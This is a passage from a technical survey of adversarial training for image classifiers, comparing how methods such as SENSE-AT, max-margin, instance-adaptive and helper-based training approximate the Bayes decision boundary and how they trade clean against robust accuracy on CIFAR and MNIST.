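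The constraint on the adversary doesn't expose this problem by itself. Suggala and colleagues count the reversed answers as errors because their reference is the classifier with zero weights. But the fragile classifier is also a Bayes classifier. If it were the reference, the constraint would forbid exactly the perturbations that change its answers, and its constrained error would be 2.3%. The right reference can't be determined from the data, so someone has to choose how the Bayes classifier extends to inputs that never occur. Under the neighbourhood-preserving rule of Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, the reference in this example would be the classifier with zero weights, because the nearest possible data point always has the same informative coordinate as the perturbed input.

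### Small clean errors and large constrained errors

Even if the data determine the Bayes classifier everywhere, a trained classifier only approximates it. Theorem 6 of Suggala and colleagues shows that a good approximation can still fail badly under adversarial perturbations. In the theorem's data, the irrelevant coordinates now contain random noise, so the best weights for them are exactly zero.

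Suppose the informative coordinate has means of +2.2 and −2.2 in the two classes, and there are 10,000 irrelevant coordinates, all with variance 1. A classifier with a weight of 2.2 on the informative coordinate and weights of +0.01 or −0.01 on the others has a clean error of 2.3%, compared with a Bayes error of 1.4%. Its clean error is low because the noise in the irrelevant coordinates mostly cancels out, but an adversary can choose changes that add up. By changing each irrelevant coordinate by 0.1, it can shift the score by 10, about twice the score's typical value, and reverse more than 95% of the classifier's answers. These changes don't affect the Bayes classifier's answer, because it depends only on the informative coordinate, so even an adversary limited by the Bayes decision boundary may make them.

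The weights in this example make an angle of about 24 degrees with those of the Bayes classifier. *Understanding and Quantifying Adversarial Examples Existence in Linear Classification* (2019) also studies linear classifiers on two normal distributions. It concludes that the angle must shrink faster than 1/√d for the error under a strong form of attack to approach the best possible. With d = 10,000 coordinates, 1/√d is about 0.6 degrees.

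Theorem 5 concerns classifiers that are too simple to match the Bayes classifier. Each input coordinate carries the same small amount of information, but the trained classifier can use only half of them. Its clean error is 15.9%, compared with 7.9% for the Bayes classifier, so it is not a close approximation. The adversary lowers every coordinate that the trained classifier uses and raises the others by the same amount. These changes cancel out in the Bayes classifier's score but add up in the trained classifier's. With 20,000 coordinates of variance 1, changing each coordinate by 0.03 is enough to reverse the trained classifier's answer on more than 95% of the inputs where the two classifiers agree.

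Suggala and colleagues state this result as an adversarial risk above 0.95, which would mean more than 95% of all inputs. That can't be right, because their definition counts an input only if the classifier initially agrees with the reference on it. The two classifiers here disagree on about 13% of inputs, so the risk can't exceed about 87%. The correction hardly weakens their conclusion.

### Why adversarial training is still needed

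In theory, ordinary training would be enough if it found the exact optimum and there were only one Bayes classifier. When either condition fails, as in these examples, clean error barely distinguishes a robust classifier from a fragile one, so training to reduce it does little or nothing to favor the robust one.

Adversarial training provides that reason. For a linear classifier with weights w and an l-infinity budget ε, the worst perturbation in the fixed ball lowers the score for the correct class by exactly

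$$\epsilon\|w\|_1=\epsilon\sum_i |w_i|.$$

In the example for Theorem 7, the sum is about 84 for the fragile classifier and 4 for the robust one. At a budget of 0.2, the adversary can lower the fragile classifier's score by about 16.8 and the robust one's by 0.8. The useless weights raise the adversarial loss without improving accuracy, so adversarial training pushes them towards zero. A general penalty on large weights would also do this, without an adversary.

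For networks, Suggala and colleagues derive an upper bound instead of an exact formula. The fixed-ball adversary adds at most ε times the average steepest slope of the network's score within each ball to the loss. For the constrained adversary, the bound is the smaller of this term and twice the largest difference between the network's score and the reference. A network can thus limit its constrained loss by changing slowly or by matching the reference closely, even where the reference changes abruptly. The bound doesn't guarantee that training will find such a network, and the experiment with TRADES shows that adversarial training can reduce accuracy even when it doesn't have to.

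### Correct answers beyond the training data

Kim and Wang partly address the problem of many Bayes classifiers. Their Theorem 2 shows that a classifier that minimises constrained risk on the observed data must also classify every permitted perturbation of those data correctly, which rules out some of the fragile Bayes classifiers.

In their example with nine small squares, each with a side of 1/6, the worst-case error over the full unit square at a budget of ε is

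$$1-9\left(\tfrac16+2\epsilon\right)^2.$$

This falls from 75% without an adversary to 43.75% at a budget of 1/24 and to zero at 1/12.

Most of this benefit comes from perturbations that never reach the Bayes boundary, and a fixed-ball adversary is also allowed to use these perturbations. At a budget of 1/24, the fixed-ball optimum has a worst-case error of at most 47%, so the constraint improves the result by only about 3 percentage points.

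Kim and Wang also conclude that any classifier with the lowest constrained risk is at least as accurate on the full distribution as the worst Bayes classifier for the observed data. This is a weak comparison because the worst Bayes classifier misclassifies everything outside the nine squares. A nearest-neighbour classifier with many samples would classify almost the whole unit square correctly without any adversary.

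The adversary also needs the true boundary in regions without data. The middle column of squares shows where the boundary is in three places, but not whether it runs straight through the gaps between them. If the boundary bent there and the reference did not, constrained training would train the network to give wrong answers in the gaps, and the observed data would not show the mistake.

### Errors near the boundary

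Kim and Wang accept the Bayes classifier's errors near its boundary as reasonable. That doesn't help a patient who is misdiagnosed because someone tampered with a measurement. An attacker also has no reason to stay on one side of the Bayes boundary, and inputs close to it are the easiest to attack.

The classifier with the lowest fixed-ball error isn't necessarily the safer choice, even though the objection is right about what to count. In Kim and Wang's example with two adjoining classes in a 60/40 split, that classifier has an error of 8% without an attack and 16% under attack, compared with 0% and 20% for the Bayes classifier. All of the 8% falls on the rarer class, so the classifier gets a fifth of that class wrong even without an attack.

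The better choice depends on how often attacks occur. If an adversary attacks a random share a of the inputs, and p is the share of the more common class, the fixed-ball optimum makes fewer errors overall only when

$$a>\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

With a 60/40 split, it is better only if the adversary attacks more than two thirds of the inputs. With a 90/10 split, the threshold falls to one ninth. The calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, which is rarely true in medicine or security. If missing the rare class is especially harmful, the Bayes classifier may be preferable even under frequent attacks.

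A suitable measure therefore depends on what the label describes and on whether a perturbation can change it:

| Use | Suitable measure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis from measurements that may be faulty or altered | Fixed-ball error against the recorded diagnosis, alongside clean error | Altering the measurement doesn't change the disease |
| Detecting harmful files | Errors on altered files that still do harm when run | Attackers can make large changes as long as the file still works |
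| Recognising digits or objects in images | Constrained error with human judgement as the reference, alongside over-robustness | A perturbation can change what the image shows |
| Finding out why a network is fragile, on synthetic data | Constrained error with the Bayes classifier as the reference, alongside the Bayes classifier's own fixed-ball error | The comparison separates failures of training from limits set by the data |

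For image recognition, the fixed ball is the simpler choice whenever the budget is too small to change what people see, because both measures then give the same result and nobody has to label the perturbed images.

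## How the unknown boundary is approximated

To keep perturbations within the Bayes boundary, an adversary must know where it is, but knowing that would already provide the classifier that training is meant to find. Kim and Wang acknowledge this circularity before they present their training method. Researchers can compute the boundary for synthetic data but have to approximate it for photographs. The Voronoi-cell approach uses the distances between training samples, while the methods below use the network being trained, a second network, or a model that generates images of each class.

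### The network as its own reference

Kim and Wang call their method SENSE-AT, short for sensible adversarial training. It changes the constrained adversary in two ways. The current network takes the place of the Bayes classifier. And because training uses cross-entropy, which depends on probabilities, it's no longer enough that the reference still gives the correct answer. The network must give the correct class y a probability above a threshold c. Writing p̂_y(z) for this probability at an input z, the adversary may move x to any point in

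$$S(x)=\{z : \|z-x\|\le\epsilon \text{ and } \hat p_y(z)>c\},$$

and it stays at x if there is no such point. They recommend a c between 0.5 and 1, so that the adversary never perturbs an image that the network gets wrong.

For an l-infinity budget, one update works like this:

1. Classify every image in the batch, and leave the misclassified ones unchanged.
2. For each of the others, take one PGD step that raises the loss, and project the result back into the fixed ball.
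3. Compute the loss at the new point. If it is above ln(1/c), the probability of the correct class has fallen below c, so return to the previous point and stop the attack.
4. Otherwise repeat from step 2, up to a set number of steps (ten in their experiments).
5. Change the network's parameters to lower the average loss on the resulting images, using their original labels.

Step 3 is the main addition to ordinary adversarial training. It requires no extra computation, because PGD already evaluates the network at each new point. Setting c = 0 removes the limit, so the adversary can use the whole ball, while c = 1 prevents any perturbation and leaves ordinary training on clean images.

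With c = 0.7, the limit on the loss is −ln 0.7, or 0.36. Suppose the network gives the correct class of an image a probability of 0.9, and a full attack would lower this to 0.2. Ordinary adversarial training would use the loss at the end of the attack, 1.61. SENSE-AT goes back to the last point where the probability was still above 0.7, so the loss is at most 0.36. Suppose the probability for another image is 0.6 before the attack. The loss exceeds the limit at the first step, so SENSE-AT leaves this image unperturbed, with a loss of 0.51.

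The attack stops the first time it crosses the limit, so if its steps are large, it may stop some distance short of the worst permitted point. Kim and Wang mention that the attack could instead add random noise and continue.

### Three groups of images

Every training image belongs to one of three groups, depending on how far the full attack would lower the probability of the correct class:

| Group | Probability of the correct class | Where the attack ends | Example with c = 0.7 | Loss |
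|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | At most c on the original image | At the original image | 0.6 | 0.51 |
| B | Above c on the original, at most c under the full attack | Where the probability reaches c | 0.9, falling to 0.2 | 0.36 |
| C | Above c even under the full attack | At the worst point in the ball | 0.95, falling to 0.8 | 0.22 |

Kim and Wang show that the loss in all three groups is the sum of two truncated losses. With x̃ for the point that the full attack reaches,

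$$\ell=\max\Big(0,\,-\ln\hat p_y(x)-\ln\tfrac1c\Big)+\min\Big(-\ln\hat p_y(\tilde x),\,\ln\tfrac1c\Big).$$

The first term is the part of the clean loss above 0.36, and the second is the adversarial loss, capped at 0.36. For the image that starts at 0.6, the terms are 0.15 and 0.36, which add up to 0.51. For the image in group B, they are 0 and 0.36. The cap prevents a few images with very high adversarial loss from dominating training.

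SENSE-AT computes the ordinary cross-entropy at the point where the attack stopped, rather than computing the two terms directly. Both terms are constant in group B, so their gradient is zero and the model would learn nothing from that group. The cross-entropy has a nonzero gradient there. Kim and Wang call this method implicit loss truncation. It also saves time, because each update needs only one version of each image.

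Lowering the loss at that point raises the probability there above c, so the next attack can go a little further. A loss below 0.36 is possible only in group C, where the adversary uses the whole ball, so training pushes all images towards that group. If they all get there, the method is identical to ordinary adversarial training. The expansion ends where going further would raise the loss on images of other classes, or where the network can't represent a more robust classifier. Nothing in the loss makes it end at the Bayes boundary.

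Results on handwritten digits suggest that the expansion can go too far. Kim and Wang's MNIST network withstood PGD on 91.7% of test digits at a budget of 0.3. Within the same budget, Tramèr and colleagues could change the digit people see in at least a fifth of cases. Unless PGD missed many errors, the network must be over-robust on roughly a tenth of digits or more, despite its constraint.

### Errors that self-reference hides

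If a network serves as its own reference, the attack can miss some of its errors, because it stops before the network's own decision boundary. In the earlier example with two adjoining classes, 40% of the data lie to the left of the true boundary at 0.5, 60% lie to the right, and the budget is 0.1. At a threshold of 0.40, the constrained error is 16%, and half of it comes from points of class 0 that the adversary moves just past the threshold. With the network as the reference, the attack on these points stops before 0.40, and this half of the error disappears.

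The other half are clean errors. These points are in group A, so they count in full and push the threshold back to the right, which means the clean data partly correct a bad reference.

For a very steep classifier with one threshold, we can calculate where the threshold settles. Under cross-entropy, each point pushes the threshold with a force proportional to one minus the probability of the correct class. With c = 0.7, a point where the attack stopped exerts a force of 0.3, and a clearly misclassified point exerts a force of almost 1. When the threshold is at 0.50, attacks bring 8% of the data up to it from the left and 12% from the right. The more common class, on the right, exerts more force, so the threshold moves left until the forces balance at 0.49. There, the left side has 8% of the data with a force of 0.3 and 0.8% with a force of almost 1, and the right side has 10.8% with a force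 of 0.3. Both sides total about 3.2.

At this threshold the clean error is 0.8%, but the true constrained error is 8.8%. More data wouldn't help, because the calculation already assumes the exact distribution. A larger c would bring the threshold closer to 0.50. Kim and Wang's optimality proof therefore doesn't apply to the loss they train with.

A much larger error can go unnoticed if the network is too simple. In Kim and Wang's Three Clusters dataset, class −1 forms one cluster around (−1, 0), and class +1 forms two, around (1, 7) and (1, −7). Each cluster has a standard deviation of 0.2, and perturbations are limited to an l2 norm of 1.6. The curved Bayes boundary is far enough from the clusters that, for more than 99.9% of points, the whole ball of allowed perturbations lies on the correct side.

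When only straight boundaries are allowed, a vertical line through 0 makes almost no clean errors, but it is so close to the clusters that the adversary can cause an error at more than 99.8% of points. A tilted line can separate class −1 from the upper cluster by a wide margin if it misclassifies the lower cluster. With 55% of class +1 in the upper cluster, the tilted line is wrong on 22.5% of the data, both with and without an attack. Its constrained risk, with the true Bayes classifier as the reference, is far lower than the vertical line's.

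SENSE-AT with c = 0.9 settled near the vertical line anyway. The attack on a point stops when the classifier's probability for the true class falls to 0.9, so the loss on a confidently classified point can't exceed 0.11, however fragile the classifier is there. Kim and Wang present this outcome as a merit because training converged and kept most of the clean accuracy, while ordinary adversarial training kept switching between the two kinds of line. Preferring this outcome is reasonable if attacks are rare. But the Bayes boundary doesn't explain the result, since hardly any perturbation in this example crosses it.

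### A separate budget for each image

*Instance adaptive adversarial training* (Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman, 2019) gives every training image its own ball, as Chowdhury and Urner do. Ideally, this is the largest ball that contains no image of another class. To show why this is needed, the paper uses a bird from CIFAR-10 whose ball of radius 8/255 contains images of a deer. Other images can be perturbed well beyond that distance without changing class.

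The training program estimates each image's radius by attacking the network in each epoch, or pass through the training set. It first tries the image's current perturbation budget plus a small step. If the network still answers correctly, the larger budget becomes the target. If not, the program tries the current budget. The target is one step lower if this attack also succeeds, and the current budget otherwise. The budget then moves a tenth of the way towards the target. With a step of 1.9 on the 0-to-255 scale, it can change by at most 0.19 per epoch, so in 100 epochs it could grow from 8 to 27.

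An untrained network predicts at random, so nearly every attack on it succeeds and the budgets shrink rapidly, although no true class has changed. Balaji and colleagues therefore use a uniform budget of 8/255 for the first five or ten epochs on CIFAR-10. The need for this warm-up shows that an image's budget measures its distance to the network's own boundary, in whatever direction PGD searches. By the end of training, the budgets roughly matched what people would expect. Ambiguous images had small budgets, and the average was about 11/255. But an over-robust network would also produce large budgets, so an average above 8/255 doesn't prove that most images can safely be perturbed by that much.

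A successful attack also shrinks the ball in every direction, including those in which the image is safe. SENSE-AT, by contrast, stops the attack early, which limits the perturbation only along the path the attack took.

*Increasing-margin* training, described in *Increasing-Margin Adversarial (IMA) Training to Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (2020), instead starts with a tiny ball around each image and grows it. Once per epoch, the program runs PGD inside each ball. If the network answers correctly at every step, the radius grows by a fixed amount. Otherwise, the program takes the last correct and first incorrect points on the attack's path and halves the gap between them ten times to find a point on the network's boundary. The new radius is the average of the old radius and the distance from the image to this point. Training then uses the clean images and the boundary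 points, all with their original labels.

The paper argues that this process reaches an equilibrium where balls of different classes collide. If two classes place equally many points at the same spot on the boundary, their combined loss is −ln(P₁P₂), where P₁ and P₂ are the network's probabilities for the two classes. With only two classes, this loss is 1.39 when both probabilities are 0.5 and 1.56 when they are 0.7 and 0.3, so moving the boundary away from that spot would raise the loss.

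The argument requires both classes to contribute equally. If one class supplies 60% of the points at a spot, the loss is lowest at probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the boundary shifts towards the rarer class. The argument also applies to any position of the boundary, because the program places the points wherever the boundary currently is. The boundary ends up midway between training images of different classes because all balls start small and grow at the same speed, so the closer class reaches the boundary first and pushes it away. This position is sensible for well-separated classes, but where classes overlap, they may not be equally probable there.

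Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, enlarge the distances directly. They define an image's margin d(x) as the length of the shortest perturbation that makes the network wrong. Max-margin adversarial training (MMA) minimises

$$\sum_{\text{correct}}\max\big(0,\,d_{\max}-d(x)\big)+\beta\sum_{\text{wrong}}L(x,y),$$

where the first sum covers correctly classified images and the second covers the rest. Training thus enlarges every margin until it reaches the cap d_max, and uses the ordinary loss L for images that the network gets wrong.

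The margin, the distance from an input to the decision boundary, is hard to optimise because changing the parameters also moves the boundary. Ding and colleagues prove that lowering the loss at the boundary point is enough to increase the margin. Suppose that after a perturbation of length δ, the highest wrong-class score exceeds the correct-class score by 2δ − 6. This difference is zero at δ = 3, so the margin is 3. An update that lowers the difference by 1 everywhere increases the margin to 3.5. For the same reason, SENSE-AT can expand its permitted region by lowering the loss at the point where the attack stopped.

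To find the boundary point, the program runs PGD and then searches along the direction of the resulting perturbation. This only approximates the shortest perturbation, since PGD's direction may be a poor one.

Ding and colleagues also use margins to explain the problem with a fixed budget. Adversarial training increases a lower bound on an image's margin if the budget is below that margin. With a larger budget, it increases only an upper bound, and the margin itself can shrink. They followed 500 CIFAR-10 images through training. With a fixed l2 budget of 2.5, 37.8% of the images ended with a margin below 0.05, compared with 20.4% under MMA. Some of the easier images ended with margins above 2.5.

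Independently of the Bayes boundary, a perturbation budget can be too large for the network at its current stage of training, even if no perturbation within the budget changes the true class. In line with this, a network trained at 24/255 from the start stayed at chance level, but one learned when its budget grew gradually to 24/255 over 50 epochs.

MMA pushes the network's decision boundary outward instead of treating it as a limit on perturbations. Each update takes a point on that boundary and trains the network to give it the original image's label, whether or not the true class has changed. Apart from the cap on perturbation size, only the images of other classes stop the expansion. They seem to stop it fairly well, because the network stayed accurate on clean images even with a cap of 32/255.

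Wu and Yu (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness*, add a term to the training loss to increase the average margin, and state that their objective still recovers the Bayes classifier as the amount of data grows without limit. This guarantee applies only where data occur, so it doesn't determine where the boundary should run in regions without data.

### A second network as the reference

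A separately trained reference breaks the feedback between a network and its own errors. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli use one in helper-based adversarial training (HAT), which they published in 2022 as *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-off*. According to *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022), HAT is a version of TRADES with one more term. PGD first finds a perturbed image x̂ in the fixed ball. The program then doubles the perturbation to create a "helper" example:

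$$x_{\text{helper}}=x+2(\hat x-x).$$

If PGD raises a colour value from 100 to 108, the helper has the value 116. A network trained beforehand only on clean images labels the helper, and the robust network learns to predict that label for it.

HAT therefore addresses a different problem from the constrained adversary. It still requires the network to keep the original label throughout the fixed ball, but discourages it from keeping that label much further out. If the Bayes boundary runs through the ball, HAT doesn't exclude the perturbations that cross it.

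*Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) also finds that adversarial training makes margins too large along the directions of attack, and uses a teacher network to moderate them. In *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting*, Hameed and Buesser (2022) propose another kind of helper example, generated during the attack with almost no extra computation. They report higher clean accuracy with no loss of robust accuracy.

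Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training*, train a clean and a robust network together. They pull the robust network's scores on a perturbed image towards the clean network's scores on the original image, so the robust network also learns which classes the image resembles. But the clean network's scores are computed from the original image, so they don't indicate whether the perturbation has changed the class.

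A network trained only on clean data would be a poor reference for strictly limiting the adversary. In Richardson and Weiss's experiments on artificial faces, such networks were fooled by perturbations little more than a quarter as large as those needed to fool the Bayes classifier. Using one as the reference would therefore rule out many perturbations that don't change the true class. The problem may be smaller when the attack targets a different network, because the perturbation then doesn't have to follow the direction in which the reference is most vulnerable.

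### Models that generate each class

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, estimate where the images of each class lie instead of relying on a classifier. They count a perturbed image x̃ with original label y as an adversarial example for a classifier f if

$$f(\tilde x)\neq y \quad\text{and}\quad p(y|\tilde x)>p(y'|\tilde x)\ \text{ for every other class } y'.$$

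The second condition means that the Bayes classifier still predicts y. This condition is meaningful only where images can occur, so Stutz and colleagues confine the adversary to the data manifold, the thin, curved region of the input space that contains realistic images.

Stutz and colleagues approximate this region with a VAE-GAN for each class. Its encoder compresses an image into a code of ten numbers, and its decoder turns a code back into an image. The adversary changes each number in the code by up to 0.3, looking for a code whose decoded image fools the classifier. On handwritten characters, this produces meaningful changes, such as removing the tail of an 8, whereas an ordinary attack adds what looks like random noise. The decoder for eights was trained only on eights, so they assume every image it produces is an eight.

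That assumption can fail where classes overlap. In the clinic, some healthy patients have measurements up to 0.6. A perfect model of healthy patients could therefore move a measurement from 0.48 to 0.53, where the disease is more probable. Enforcing the second condition requires comparing the models of all classes at the new point.

Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps, can be used to approximate the Bayes decision boundary. In *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023) use one to estimate how probable an image is under each class, then apply Bayes' theorem to get the class probabilities. If the estimates were exact, this would be the Bayes classifier. The estimates are least reliable for images unlike the training data, and many adversarial examples are such images.

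Stutz and colleagues measured how far adversarial examples are from the manifold on FONTS, a dataset whose manifold they knew exactly. It contains the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, with random shifts, rotations and distortions. Ordinary adversarial examples left the manifold almost at a right angle, and the closest point on it was nearly always the original image. The search for the closest point kept the letter and typeface fixed, so it couldn't have found a different letter nearby. But the distances show that these images lie outside the support.

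An adversary confined to the manifold therefore can't do most of what an ordinary attack does. The examples it finds are closer to ordinary test errors, and networks with lower test error had fewer of them. Training on these examples improved clean accuracy, most of all when there were few training images. But it isn't a substitute for adversarial training. When Stutz and colleagues varied only the amount of ordinary training data, test error fell with more data but robustness in the fixed ball hardly changed.

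The benefit also depends on the quality of the generator. The learned decoder was good enough to preserve the benefit on FONTS, but the gain was smaller on handwritten characters and mostly vanished on pictures of clothing. On photographs of faces, most of the generated adversarial examples didn't look realistic. For the characters and clothing, Stutz and colleagues recovered the gain without a generator by letting the adversary shift, shear, scale and rotate the images. These changes are commonly known to preserve the class, but they cover only a small part of how real images vary.

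### When the estimated boundary is in the wrong place

Suppose the true class of an image changes 6 colour steps away in the direction of the attack, and the budget is 8 steps. If the estimated boundary is too near, at 4, training leaves out the perturbations between 4 and 6. The network may then fail on them even though the class is still the same, which reduces robustness. If the estimate is too far, at 10, the adversary can use the full budget, and training attaches the old label to perturbations between 6 and 8. This produces over-robustness, and it also lowers clean accuracy if real images of the other class occur in that range.

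SENSE-AT still applies the perturbation budget, so even when its estimate places the boundary too far away, its perturbations are no larger than those allowed in ordinary adversarial training. The budgets of Balaji and colleagues and the margins in MMA can exceed 8/255, so mistakes in estimating the boundary can be larger.

Weak attacks make such mistakes more likely, because a boundary that PGD fails to find looks farther away than it is. Ding and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained only on boundary points and misclassified images. The loss became so flat around each image that PGD had trouble finding the boundary, so they added the loss on clean images, with a third of the total weight, to make the slope steeper again.

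A misplaced boundary between two classes is too close to one and too far from the other. Suggala and colleagues briefly discuss how their objective, R(f) + λR_adv(f), behaves when the reference isn't a Bayes classifier. The clean risk, R(f), pulls the optimum towards the Bayes classifier, and the adversarial risk, R_adv(f), pulls it towards the reference. They conclude that the optimum is close to the Bayes classifier when λ is small and close to the reference when λ is large.

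The best classifier can change abruptly as λ increases. In the example with two adjoining classes, if the reference's threshold is 0.45, a classifier that matches the reference has a clean error of 4% and no adversarial risk. The Bayes classifier has no clean error but an adversarial risk of 12%, because the adversary can push points from between 0.5 and 0.6 to just below 0.5, where the reference still assigns class 1. The best single-threshold classifier is the Bayes classifier if λ is below 1/3 and the reference if λ is above 1/3, and never one with a threshold in between.

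At λ = 1, any reference with a threshold between 0.35 and about 0.57 is itself the best classifier when judged against that reference. Suppose each trained network becomes the fixed reference for the next one. If the first network's threshold is just above 0.35, every later network can keep that threshold and its clean error of almost 12%. SENSE-AT is less prone to this problem because its reference changes with every update and its clean errors always count in full.

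Tests on photographs with a fixed perturbation limit can't show whether an estimate places the Bayes boundary too close to an image or too far from it. If the network changes its answer within the limit, the test counts an error. The network may be right, because the perturbation has changed the true class, or its training may have stopped the adversary before it reached the true boundary. To tell these cases apart, someone has to label the perturbed image or repeat the test on synthetic data with a known Bayes classifier.

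## What the methods do to clean and robust accuracy in tests

Robust networks are still less accurate on clean images than ordinary ones. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (Wang and Liu, 2025) compares 13 methods of training on CIFAR-10 without images from outside the dataset. The most robust network reached 55.79% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. Its clean accuracy was 87.57%, about 7 points below that of ordinary training. The network that Mądry and colleagues published in 2017 had almost the same clean accuracy, 87.14%, but its robust accuracy was nearly 12 points lower, at 44.04%.

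Much of the improvement in clean and robust accuracy comes from changes unrelated to the Bayes boundary, such as using a larger network. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) used ordinary adversarial training on networks of two sizes. Replacing ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, with the larger WideResNet-28-10 raised clean accuracy from 82.92% to 87.49% and robust accuracy from 46.74% to 50.96%, as one would expect if limited network capacity causes part of the loss of accuracy.

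Averaging a network's parameters over the course of training also helps. With it, ordinary adversarial training reaches 83.50% clean and 49.89% robust accuracy on PreActResNet-18, a close relative of ResNet-18. More data can help further. In 2022, Pang and colleagues trained a larger network with a million generated images and reached 88.1% clean and 61.5% robust accuracy, both higher than those of the best network in Wang and Liu's comparison.

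Accuracy is much lower on datasets with more classes. At the same budget, the highest robust accuracy Wang and colleagues measured for their own methods was 28.52% on CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and 22.12% on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. These networks had clean accuracies of 58.30% and 47.96%, respectively.

### SENSE-AT under PGD

SENSE-AT stops each training attack when the network's probability for the correct class falls to a threshold c. With c = 0.5 and a WideResNet-34-10, Kim and Wang measured 90.96% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, about 3 points above the highest clean accuracy in Wang and Liu's comparison. Robust accuracy was 49.14% against PGD with 100 steps and five random starts.

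Under the same attack, TRADES had a robust accuracy of 55.40% and a clean accuracy of 84.92%. SENSE-AT's clean accuracy was 6.0 points higher than that of TRADES and its robust accuracy was 6.3 points lower, although Kim and Wang describe its robustness as comparable to that of other methods.

SENSE-AT had the highest accuracy of the five methods tested against the single-step FGSM attack, at 65.52%, but came fourth against PGD, a stronger attack. Moving from FGSM to PGD lowered SENSE-AT's accuracy by 16.4 points and that of TRADES by 5.5 points. Instance adaptive and max-margin training, which also adapt perturbations to each image, lost 12.2 and 16.5 points.

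Given this pattern, the PGD figure is doubtful too, since a stronger attack might lower it further. When Kim and Wang increased the number of random starts from five to twenty on 100 test images, accuracy fell by about another 2 points. AutoAttack has lowered the published figures of many other defences. The 49.14% is therefore weak evidence that SENSE-AT keeps most of the robustness of TRADES. Even AutoAttack may miss errors, and Croce and colleagues invite researchers to submit attacks designed for particular networks, so that new defences don't just adapt to their benchmark.

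Kim and Wang also tried two other kinds of attack, which are less informative. DeepFool, which looks for small perturbations that change the network's answer, raised accuracy for max-margin training and lowered it by less than half a percentage point for the other methods. The other attack used perturbed images made by attacking a different network, as an attacker without access to the target might do. SENSE-AT showed no advantage on these images either, classifying between 63.8% and 71.5% of them correctly, compared with between 66.1% and 73.1% for TRADES.

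### How much robustness small networks keep

Kim and Wang designed SENSE-AT partly for networks that are too small to be both accurate and robust. When they trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, ordinary adversarial training failed at all three learning rates they tried, and the network assigned every image to the same class. SENSE-AT never failed in this way, but its robustness depended heavily on c. At c = 0.1, clean accuracy was 57.9% and robust accuracy was 25.9%. At c = 0.7, they were 67.4% and 0.7%, close to the 68.8% and 0% from training on clean images alone.

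A somewhat larger network could learn from ordinary adversarial training, which gave it 49.1% clean and 31.5% robust accuracy. SENSE-AT with c = 0.1 raised clean accuracy by 12.4 points and lowered robust accuracy by 3.9 points, which is a good tradeoff for many uses. But Kim and Wang recommend a c of 0.5 to 1, and at c = 0.5 robust accuracy fell to 11.2%. Within the recommended range, these small networks mostly kept their clean accuracy by giving up robustness.

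Deeper networks did better with c = 0.7. On the first 1,000 test images, ResNet-20 had 87.5% clean and 26.5% robust accuracy, and ResNet-56 had 89.5% and 34.3%. Both have far fewer parameters than WideResNet-34-10, by factors of 179 and 57. Clean accuracy rose by 2 points between the two networks, while robust accuracy rose by almost 8, so robustness benefited much more from the extra capacity. (Kim and Wang write that all these networks have more than half the robust accuracy of TRADES, but ResNet-20 falls just short.)

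The effect of the threshold c on a large network is less clear. Kim and Wang write that robust accuracy tends to fall as c rises, but in their tests of WideResNet-34-10 it rose from 44.7% at c = 0.1 to 49.4% at c = 0.7. They trained the network with c = 0.1 for 200 epochs and the one with c = 0.7 for 254, so c may not be the only cause of the difference.

On MNIST with a perturbation budget of 0.3, SENSE-AT reached 91.7% robust accuracy and 99.5% clean accuracy. Ordinary adversarial training failed on the three smallest networks in that experiment, including one that could exceed 99% accuracy when trained on clean digits. These results support the claim that SENSE-AT makes training more stable.

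### Max-margin, instance adaptive and helper-based training

Max-margin training enlarges the distance from each image to the network's boundary. Wang and Liu list a WideResNet-34-10 trained this way with 87.80% clean accuracy and 43.10% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. With ordinary adversarial training and averaged parameters, the same architecture reaches 87.66% and 52.65%. Max-margin training therefore has practically the same clean accuracy, but its robust accuracy is 9.55 points lower.

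On PreActResNet-18, the smaller network, max-margin training has 2.0 points higher clean accuracy but 12.7 points lower robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100, its clean accuracy is 3.3 points higher and its robust accuracy is 7.4 points lower. On the larger network, it has almost no advantage in clean accuracy.

Kim and Wang used the published code to train a network with instance adaptive training, which gives each image its own perturbation budget. The network had 89.55% clean accuracy and 50.04% accuracy against their PGD attack. Compared with TRADES, its clean accuracy was 4.6 points higher and its robust accuracy 5.4 points lower, which is close to the trade-off with SENSE-AT.

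Helper-based training uses a network trained on clean images to label points beyond the fixed ball. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, Wang and colleagues list 59.19% clean accuracy and 23.75% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 56.56% and 25.02% for ordinary adversarial training. Clean accuracy therefore rises by 2.6 points and robust accuracy falls by 1.3, which is a better trade-off than max-margin training gives.

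Some methods, including GAIRAT and MAIL, take the opposite approach and give images near the network's boundary more weight in training. On CIFAR-10 with PreActResNet-18, GAIRAT has a robust accuracy of 37.70% and MAIL 39.60%. Ordinary adversarial training with averaged parameters reaches 49.89% and also has higher clean accuracy. So the poor results of max-margin training don't mean that images near the boundary need stronger training.

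Differences between papers limit these comparisons. Wang and colleagues list MAIL's clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 as 60.74% in one comparison and 46.50% in another. They took the two figures from different earlier papers, which used nearly identical networks. Training settings can evidently matter more than the choice of method, so the most reliable comparisons come from researchers who retrained the competing methods themselves.

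### Weaker perturbations near the network's boundary

Wang and colleagues tested directly whether images near the boundary need smaller perturbations. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs with a perturbation budget of 8/255, leaving misclassified images unperturbed. They called a correctly classified image a boundary sample if an attack with a tenth of that budget, 0.8/255, could change the network's prediction. In separate runs, they reduced the perturbations to 0.8/255 or to zero for either the boundary samples or the other correctly classified images.

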